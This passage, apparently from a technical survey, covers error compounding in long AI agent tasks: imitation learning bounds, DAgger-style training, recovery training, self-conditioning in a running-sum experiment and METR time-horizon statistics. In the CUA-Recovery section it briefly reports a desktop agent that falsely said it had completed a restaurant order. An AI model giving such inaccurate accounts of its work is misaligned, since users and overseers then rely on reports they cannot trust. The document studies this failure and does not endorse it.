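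Suppose the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the learner chooses among |Π| possible policies, and it sees n expert runs. If the expert is deterministic and its policy is one of the candidates, the learner's shortfall in reward is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

8R · log(2|Π| / δ) / n

The length of the task, T, doesn't appear. If every step can earn up to 1 point, then R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T rather than T². Linear growth also requires that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. Otherwise the number of possible policies grows with the length of the task, and the shortfall again grows in proportion to T².

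This result is consistent with the earlier bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. Suppose we compare a learner with 1,000 expert runs of 100 steps and find 100 disagreements, a rate of 0.001 per step. If they fall in 100 different runs, one run in ten may go off course, which could waste 10 steps per run on average. If they all fall in a single run, the average waste is at most 0.1 steps. Foster and colleagues bound the share of runs that contain any disagreement, and with the logarithmic loss this share shrinks as n grows, however long the runs are. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised shortfall did not increase with the length of the task.

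They also proved that under these conditions no interactive method, including DAgger, can do better across all problems. But the kart's linear formula almost certainly couldn't reproduce a human's steering, so the theorem doesn't cover the driving test. Another exception is an expert that acts partly at random. With such an expert, and with reward accruing at every step, the number of demonstrations needed may grow with T², even for methods that can query the expert.

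### Small errors in continuous actions

A learner that chooses between "left" and "right" can match the expert exactly, but one that sets a joystick will nearly always be slightly off. If a deviation grows by 10% at each step, one that starts at 0.001 reaches almost 14 after 100 steps.

Errors can grow exponentially even in some stable systems, not only in unstable ones such as a broom balanced on a hand. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves this for a system where disturbances die away quickly, both by themselves and with the expert in control.

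Their proof uses two hypothetical machines that the learner can't distinguish using the expert demonstrations. Each machine has its own expert, whose policy keeps that machine stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it would not imitate either expert. A learner that copies the demonstrations well therefore destabilises one of the machines, and its small errors grow on that machine.

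The result applies to learners whose actions change smoothly with the current state and have either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. Robotics researchers already use methods it doesn't cover. For example, a robot can commit to several actions at a time without checking the state in between, which reduced the error in the paper's simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states also help. If the machine may be unstable, no method that learns only from demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth.

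This result doesn't carry over directly to language agents, because they choose from a finite list of tokens. Simchowitz and colleagues say that with such discrete choices, error grows at most polynomially with the length of the task.

### Training language agents on their own runs

Developers often train a small model, the student, by fine-tuning it on complete runs by a stronger model, the teacher. This is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, but the assumptions behind the favourable theorem are doubtful here because a small student probably can't copy a large teacher exactly, and the teacher usually picks its tokens partly at random.

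In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how far such students drift from their teacher on ten software problems. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and compared the student's histories with the teacher's. The distance between them dipped until about turn 10, then rose sharply until turn 30 and more slowly after that. Some of this drift may be harmless, since two agents can solve a problem by different routes.

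The researchers wanted to train on the situations students get into, so they let the student start each task and had the teacher take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. They kept only runs that solved the problem, and trained the student only on the teacher's part. A student with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Training on 3,000 complete teacher runs raised this to 36.0%, while training instead on 961 handover runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%.

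When the researchers also trained on the student's part of the handover runs, the score was only 31.8%, and nearly all of the gain disappeared. Training this student only on its own successful runs made it considerably worse. A run can pass every test and still contain bad steps, such as reading the same file repeatedly. The student's runs were useful for the situations they reached, but its actions there were often not worth copying.

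Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original method in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. They chose at random whether the student or the teacher would act at each turn, and had the teacher act less often as training went on. The teacher supplied the correct action for every turn, including those where the student had acted. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, out of 466 from SWE-bench Verified.

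| Training method | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Fine-tuning on teacher runs | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Plain imitation accounts for most of the improvement. For the smaller student, DAgger-style mixing adds 4.4 points to it, or about 20 tasks.

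Li and colleagues also compared the smaller student's token probabilities with the teacher's in situations that the student had reached. With plain fine-tuning, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With the mixed runs, it stayed near 0.10. This is consistent with fine-tuning on teacher runs failing to cover some of the situations that students reach.

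*On-policy distillation*, the third method in the table, lets the student act throughout while the teacher scores each token the student writes. DAgger's theory assumes the expert's answers are always correct, but a language model teacher may be unreliable in the unfamiliar situations a weak student creates. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) argues that early student errors make the teacher's later guidance less dependable. *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026) reports that the student's text becomes steadily less probable under the teacher model as a run goes on, and that longer training doesn't fix this. Its remedy is to let the teacher take some of the turns early in training. *UOPD* (2026) instead uses the teacher's uncertainty about each proposed action to decide when to intervene.

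### Training on recovery

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent that works by typing commands, starting from points where a run has already gone wrong. The researchers let a model with 9 billion parameters attempt tasks and saved the state of the computer after each failure. A stronger model, told only that the attempt had failed, then continued from there. The small model first trained on the successful repairs. It then made 16 attempts from each state saved after its own new failures, and training reinforced the attempts that passed.

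Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 20.2% to 34.8%. Some of this gain must come from the stronger model's examples and from extra practice. TMax-9B, a model of the same size trained without this focus on recovery, scores 27.2%, though its developers may have tested it under different conditions. Xie and colleagues also made a closer comparison, with a model trained by standard reinforcement learning, and theirs recovered more often in all five categories of error they examined.

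In this training, the agent is told that something has gone wrong, but in a real run it may have to notice for itself, as Gemini CLI failed to do with its missing folder. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such hidden errors in agents that operate desktop programs. In one run, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. The agent failed to open his order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished. Across the failures the researchers annotated, the median delay between an error and its first visible sign was 17 steps. The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots, so evidence of the original error could disappear from view soon after that first sign.

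The researchers had agents take over failed runs up to 25 steps after the decisive error. They presented the earlier history as the agent's own and gave no warning of the error. No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors. Agents that did well on the tasks could still miss most errors. Kimi-K3, a strong open model, solved 66.9% of tasks in the desktop benchmark MyPCBench when it started fresh, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

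Hu and colleagues then trained a model with 35 billion parameters on 8,577 recoveries. The model had usually produced these itself using hints about the error, which the researchers removed before training so that it would learn to find errors without them. Its success rate from a fresh start, counting the best of three attempts, rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on MyPCBench. The rise from 24.1% to 34.9% on Odysseys, a separate benchmark, is better evidence of general improvement, because the training tasks were built from MyPCBench tasks. On failed runs that were not in its training data, the share of errors it detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, so it still missed nearly two thirds.

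## Per-step errors in a long running-sum task

A mistake in imitation learning is serious because it takes the learner into situations it never trained on. But long tasks would often fail even if no mistake affected any later step, because each step is another chance to go wrong. According to a well-known argument, language models are therefore bound to fail on long outputs. We can compare this argument with the results of a 2025 experiment in which models performed a long task made up of easy steps.

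### The independence argument

Researchers usually credit the argument to Yann LeCun, then at Meta and New York University (NYU). He put it on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for NYU's March 2023 debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* An *autoregressive* model writes each token based on the tokens before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and these errors are independent. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls towards zero as n grows.

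Likewise, if each of an agent's steps succeeds with probability p, the first t steps all succeed with probability pᵗ. To find the length H at which the success rate has fallen to s, we set p^H equal to s and take logarithms:

H · ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calls H the *horizon length*. With the success probability s set to 0.5, an agent that is 99% accurate per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% accurate has a horizon of about 693.

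| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When p is close to 1, the horizon at even odds is roughly 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Raising p from 99.0% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds almost 350. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the length of task a model can complete can grow fast even when progress on tests of short tasks looks slow. This is a reason for optimism about language models, although LeCun used the same formula to argue against them.

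### Objections to the formula

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the agent never repairs a mistake. LeCun acknowledged the weakness of his version in a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), calling the independence of errors "a very strong assumption".

The formula holds whenever the hazard is constant, whatever happens after the first mistake, so it requires slightly less than full independence. The next section covers METR's software tasks, which provide evidence on whether the hazard is constant in realistic work.

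Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that some tokens are much riskier than others. They divide an answer of n tokens into k key tokens, such as those that state facts, and a remainder that grammar and context make easy to predict:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They suggest that e_non approaches zero as the context grows, and that k grows more slowly than n. Success would then decline much more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts, and might level off.

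The second suggestion is weaker. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share stays fixed, k grows in proportion to n and accuracy still declines exponentially. With a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 40% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about 0.01% of the time. They describe their model as a synthesis of other work and have not fitted it to data.

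Repair may matter more for agents, since they can check their work. In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) proposes a model in which a system moves between being on course and off course. If it has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and a 10% chance of returning, in the long run it is on course about 91% of the time, regardless of task length. Miranda suggests testing whether the model fits systems with an automatic checker better than LeCun's formula does, but reports no results.

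Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, also argue that a program could catch errors and backtrack, provided that the model is nearly always right at each step. They then show that it isn't on one task, finding the path from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. In training, the model sees the correct path up to each step, so after the first move it can find the next point by looking up a single connection. It learns this lookup but not which branch to take at the start. It therefore fails at its first real decision, before errors could accumulate.

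### A dictionary and a running total

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan or because they make mistakes carrying out a plan, so they gave the models the plan and all the knowledge it required.

Each run began with a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In the basic version, the model received one word per turn, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, running each model 100 times. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

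All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. Larger models completed more turns before making a mistake, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made one within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance of an error-free run would fall to half only at turn 69. For it to fall to half at turn 15, a constant accuracy would have to be about 95.5%, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect first turn. The assumption of constant accuracy therefore looks wrong here.

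The researchers counted answers that broke the required format as errors, along with wrong sums. About one sample in ten broke the format, and the rate was higher for Qwen3-8B, which tended to write out the addition in the space meant for the total.

Models made almost no errors when they did only one part of the task, either looking up numbers or adding two numbers. Their accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and kept a running total, and faster when they also had to look up each number. The main difficulty seems to be keeping track of the total while doing something else.

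Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a possible reason why models fail at long, repetitive tasks. They argue that small errors add up in a model's attention mechanism, the part that draws on earlier text, until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. They predict accuracy from the complexity of the task with only two parameters, which correspond to a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. The predictions fitted results from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 well on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

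### Task accuracy and turn accuracy

*Task accuracy* at a given turn is the share of runs with no mistake up to that point. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

Suppose the correct total is 57 but the model reports 60, and the next word is worth −64. The correct total is now −7. If the model reports −4, it has correctly added −64 to its own wrong total, so the turn counts as correct for turn accuracy. For task accuracy, the run had already failed when the model reported 60.

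A run counts as failed from its first mistake onward, so the effect of that mistake on later turns can't lower task accuracy. When Qwen3-32B's task accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns, the drop came entirely from first mistakes, made while the history was still free of errors. A model's reaction to its own errors is measurable only through turn accuracy or its chance of getting back to the correct total.

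### False and corrected histories

Turn accuracy also fell as the runs went on. One possible reason is that models get worse as their context grows, whatever it contains. Another is self-conditioning, in which a model makes more mistakes because its context contains its earlier ones. An ordinary run can't separate the two, because the context gets longer as the mistakes accumulate.

Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of context length from the effect of earlier errors by rewriting the history. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share would be wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline since turn 1 had to come from the length of the context. When some were wrong, the context was just as long, so any further decline had to come from the errors.

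Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even when the history was fully correct, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased.

Larger models lost less accuracy as the task got longer. Three very large ones, Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

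If a model noticed the false totals and returned to the true one, turn accuracy would count this as a mistake, because the new total wouldn't follow from the last one in the history. This probably doesn't explain the result. To work out the true total at turn 100 from the beginning, a model would have to add 100 numbers, and in a separate test none of the large models could reliably add more than six in one reply without written reasoning.

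Sinha and colleagues hypothesize that self-conditioning is a side effect of how language models learn. Much of their training rewards them for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong sums may well continue with another wrong sum. In their account, the same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which could explain why larger models are no less prone to self-conditioning.

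They also compare self-conditioning to *hallucination snowballing*, which Muru Zhang and colleagues described in 2023. In snowballing, a model makes a false claim and then makes more false claims that fit it. Gemini CLI did something similar when it assumed that its folder existed and later concluded that it had destroyed Gupta's files. In the running sum, however, a new error doesn't follow logically from an old one. The number for "coach" is −31 whether the previous total was right or wrong, and adding it is no harder after a mistake.

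### Thinking, shorter histories and self-checks

The Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In this mode, they did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter how many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

There are at least two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning trains these models to reach correct answers, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes the model's reasoning from the history after each turn, so the model may approach the next turn more independently. In the experiments, the models' written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers.

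Prompting the Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop them from becoming less accurate as the history filled with errors. This comparison is imperfect because the models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The researchers therefore had to generate artificial reasoning to go with the false answers, which gave the models more faulty material to imitate.

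Removing old turns from the history also helped. When the researchers limited Gemma 3 12B's history to its most recent turns, it did better the fewer turns they kept. Old turns can be dropped because the task requires only the latest total and the current word, just as an agent in the tiger problem needs only its current belief. But shortening the history doesn't correct the latest total if it is wrong, and can remove the evidence needed to correct it, as happened when the desktop agents that Hu and colleagues studied could no longer see older screenshots.

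Asking models to check themselves was less successful. At each turn, the researchers told the model to verify its previous total and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step improved at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of context sooner and then did even worse. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic errors in the checks.

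*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, likewise reports that self-correction is unreliable without outside evidence, and lists this among the field's most consequential findings. Majority voting over several answers per turn helped only a little in the running-sum task, though voting at each step has worked much better in a million-step puzzle.

### Long sums in a single reply

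Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and asked for the final total in one reply. For each model, they searched for the largest number of words at which the total was right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 (670 billion parameters) and Kimi-K2 (about a trillion) could not handle more than six words at that accuracy. DeepSeek R1, the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100.

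The table shows 2025 results for four commercial models that reason before answering. The last column gives the constant per-step accuracy that would produce each result, calculated by inverting the horizon formula.

| Model | Longest sum at 80% success | Equivalent accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

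GPT-5's sum is five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's, yet their equivalent per-step accuracies differ by only 0.04 percentage points. These equivalents are only a way to compare the models, because a model that reasons in writing can correct itself before it answers. The lengths of the sums are also approximate, since each frontier model had only 20 to 50 runs.

Adding a list of numbers is an unusually easy long task because a model could in principle add them in parallel. The researchers therefore tested models on multiplying a chain of two-by-two matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they did much better with it.

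### A counter that kept its wrong value

A later experiment, in Serval's *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), tested how models keep track of something even simpler. Serval gave 400 records to Qwen3-8B, one at a time, with thinking switched off. For each record, the model had to write how many records it had received so far, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its history. Serval did 20 runs on each of two machines.

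The count was right in all 8,000 steps on each machine, even though accuracy on the running sum declined. Adding 1 to the last count is much easier than looking up a two-digit number and adding it to a total.

Errors in spotting duplicates increased from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. But some of the later steps were harder, because nearly all the repeats from 150 or more records earlier came in the second half. When the repeat was only 5 or 40 records away, the model missed 7 out of 120 in the first half and 4 out of 100 in the second. It also flagged new codes as duplicates far more often in the second half, when there were more old codes to confuse them with. The hazard can therefore rise because the steps get harder, even if the model handles equally hard steps as well as before.

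Self-conditioning doesn't seem necessary for this rise. When Serval looked only at steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, errors in spotting duplicates still became more frequent, though there were only five such errors after step 200 on each machine.

Serval then changed the count in the model's history, around step 100, to a number that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and 16 to 20 steps later its count was still exactly 10 too high. The model had made every update in that stretch correctly. The original error persisted without causing new ones in the count, so this was not self-conditioning.

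In another 20 runs, a program inserted the correct count before each later message, and the model returned to the correct count within two steps. The same reminder also helped when a block of irrelevant text came before each message. Over 200 steps, the count went wrong in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none when the reminder followed the irrelevant text. When neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder, the count went wrong in 19 of 20 runs.

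A single reminder, given just after the first mistake, was much less reliable, because the many wrong numbers in the history also influenced later steps. It kept the count right for the rest of the run in only 4 of 15 cases, and in 5 cases the count never became correct again.

The reminders depended on a program that always knew the right answer, and an agent usually doesn't have one. For some facts, the agent can approximate this by checking the environment again, for example by listing a folder by its full path before each command that depends on it. Serval tested one small model on one artificial task, and it is unclear how often reminders would be necessary for other models or tasks.

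Newer models still tend to do worse on longer tasks, at least in some settings. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for working 3D worlds, and average scores on one of the tests fall steadily as the number of stages rises. GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high at 13 stages as it did on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, so the software around a model can make a large difference. The benchmark did not compare clean and faulty histories, so we can't tell from its results whether these models self-condition.

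### Estimates for agent benchmarks

To see whether self-conditioning matters outside artificial tasks, Sinha and colleagues examined a published collection of failed agent runs on three benchmarks. Other researchers had annotated each failure with its cause. GAIA consists of questions that require research and tools, ALFWorld of household tasks in a text-based simulation, and WebShop of shopping tasks in a simulated online store.

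The researchers looked for runs in which an agent kept repeating earlier mistakes until it failed. They also included cases where an agent noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause because of its earlier output. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

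Sinha and colleagues caution that judging which steps in these tasks are correct is subjective. The estimates also can't show that earlier mistakes caused later ones. An agent may repeat a bad search because its history is full of bad searches, or because it has no better idea, in which case it would have done the same with a clean history.

In the running-sum experiment, the researchers could separate these explanations because they could change an old answer without changing the rest of the task. This is much harder in ALFWorld. If an agent puts a cup in the wrong cupboard, deleting that action from its history doesn't move the cup. A fair comparison would also need a copy of the simulated house in which the mistake never happened.

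## Failure rates on longer tasks in METR's software suite

In the running-sum task, models became more likely to make a mistake as a run went on, even when they had made none so far. Every turn of that task is alike, so a rising hazard is easy to see. Software work doesn't divide into equal steps, so researchers have mostly studied its hazard by comparing agents' success on short and long tasks, using data from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley.

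### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled human takes to complete it. It pays professionals to attempt the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. The original suite of March 2025 had 170 tasks and the current one, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For 29% of the current tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

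An agent attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's *50% time horizon*, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon follows from the same two numbers:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

An agent with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. These figures describe task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading them as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

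An agent that makes a mistake and repairs it still passes, because only the final result is scored. The scores also don't show when a failed run went wrong. A hazard rate estimated from these scores is the rate of fatal failures per minute of the time a human would need, and it comes from comparing different tasks, not from following a single run.

### Ord's half-life

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggested a simple account of METR's first results. In this account, each agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This is the independence formula from the running-sum section, with human minutes in place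 of steps.

To check the idea, Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published plots for six agents. He judged that they fit about as well overall as METR's own curves, better for some agents and worse for others, even though an exponential has one adjustable parameter and METR's curve has two. He did not formally test the fit, but said that someone should.

A constant hazard also makes a prediction that anyone can check:

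80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The best agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had horizons of 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The human professionals fitted the constant-hazard model less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. From that, a constant hazard predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the human curve may combine people of different ability.

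### The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5

In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. With a constant hazard, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes.

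The 27-minute figure is weaker evidence against a half-life than it looks, because it comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. In METR's formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so a large ratio just means the fitted curve is shallow. METR (2026) pointed out in a January note on the method's limits that the curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately, and an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on hard tasks.

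A few failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the whole curve. METR (2026) showed this in March with Claude Opus 4.6 by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes.

Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty on steep curves, which generally lowered the 80% horizons. METR now calls the penalty a mistake. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites METR's March 2026 figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

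| Agent and source of the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, any agent | – | – | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 | 55 min | 20 min | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 289 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026, newer suite | 719 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio moved from one side of Ord's prediction to the other. Opus 4.5's ratio is just as sensitive. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) refitted Opus 4.5's results on the original suite with a somewhat different procedure and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes and a slope that implies a ratio of about 0.25. Errors in the human times matter too, because if a long task is listed with too short a time, failing it looks like failing an easy task. METR believes that 80% of its expert estimates are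 within a factor of four of the true length, a range wide enough to allow many such errors.

So a ratio of 0.09 is fairly weak evidence that success declines slowly as tasks get longer, and it can't explain why the decline is slow.

### A falling hazard and Ord's change of mind

Hamilton (2026) tried a different curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The *Weibull* curve adds one number to Ord's exponential:

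P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

λ sets the time scale. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, and if κ is below 1, it falls as t grows. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for humans. He took this to mean that agents "get better over time" during a task.

Ord was persuaded, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) he withdrew the half-life model as his best guess because κ was significantly below 1 for every AI model. This meant that agents would do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. He was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had much the same κ as other agents, because its low 80% horizon had led him to expect a κ closer to that of humans.

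The Weibull curve fits the data no better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton compared the two on 14 language models, and each fitted better on seven. The curves nearly coincide in the middle but differ at the ends. Ord notes that the 99% horizon under the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that under the logistic. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than its whole suite contains.

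### Mixed difficulty

The hazard can fall across a set of tasks even if it stays constant on each one. For example, it would fall across 1,000 long tasks if an agent had a constant 1% chance of failing at each step on half of them and a constant 10% chance on the other half.

| Steps completed | Easy tasks still going | Hard tasks still going | Failure rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
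| 10 | 452 | 174 | 3.5% |
| 20 | 409 | 61 | 2.2% |
| 50 | 303 | 3 | 1.1% |

The pooled rate falls because the hard tasks fail first. After 20 steps they make up only 13% of the tasks still running. The 80% horizon of this mixture is about 4 steps and the 50% horizon is about 17, a ratio of 0.24. Mixing two constant hazards is therefore enough to push the ratio well below 0.32. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

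The pooled failure rates would look the same if the agent really improved during a run as they do for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose all 1,000 tasks are alike, and the agent's failure rate per step falls from 5.5% to 2.2% over 20 steps as it learns the code and gets better at catching its own mistakes. A supervisor who knows only that 20 steps have gone well should expect a 2.2% failure rate at the next step in both cases. But if the supervisor knows that a task in the mixture is hard, the expected rate is still 10%, because the agent got through the first 20 steps by luck.

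Running each task twice can distinguish the two cases. In both, a single run completes 20 steps 47% of the time on average. With the mixture, the agent completes them in 82% of runs on an easy task and 12% on a hard one, so both runs of the same task succeed about 34% of the time. If all the tasks were equally hard, both runs would succeed about 22% of the time.

In METR's data, repeated runs of the same task by the same agent usually have the same outcome. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of all sets of repeated runs, every run had the same result, compared with about 60% expected if success depended only on the agent and the length of the task. Tasks of equal length must therefore differ a lot in how hard they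 are for an agent.

### What repeated runs suggest about the hazard

Zhao proves that METR's curves alone can't show that the hazard falls. Whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, tasks with constant hazards could produce exactly the same logistic curve, and so could tasks with rising hazards. The same is true of Hamilton's Weibull curves at any κ below 1.

The paper then uses repeated runs to check whether the hazard rises or falls during a task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a task is exactly as hard as succeeding once at a similar task of double the length, since requiring a second success and doubling the length both square the probability of success. This also holds when tasks vary in difficulty, provided the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. The equivalent single task has to be more than twice as long if the hazard falls during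 a task, and less than twice as long if it rises.

For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the equivalent task was only about 1.35 times as long, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 1.7. Zhao used pairs of runs from separate batches because a fault affecting a whole batch would make its runs agree, which would look like a rising hazard. The ratio was below two for all five leading models on that suite, and for three of the five on the newer suite for which Zhao could make this comparison. No model on either suite had an interval entirely above two, which would have clearly indicated a falling hazard.

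Combining tasks that differ in difficulty flattens the curve of success against task length, which explains the strange direction of this result. If tasks of equal length differ as much as the repeated runs suggest, METR's combined curve should be very shallow. It is steeper than that, so success on the individual tasks must fall quite fast with length.

Zhao's results do not yet establish that agents' errors compound within METR's tasks. The paper is a new single-author preprint, and when Zhao used only the newer tasks with measured human times, every leading model's interval included a constant hazard. Long tasks may also be harder per minute from the start, which would produce the same result without any change during the run. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao proposes running the same task at several lengths and inserting errors, much as Sinha and colleagues did with their sums.

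The test also assumes that the overall curve is logistic, which Nguyen and Fithian's results give reason to doubt. They allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to curve, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs steadily on either side. Their curves predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. With a constant hazard, an agent that succeeds on 80% of 3-minute tasks should succeed on only 11% of 30-minute ones, but the data show no drop close to that size. So whatever makes METR's tasks hard doesn't accumulate evenly with each human minute.

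### The newest horizons

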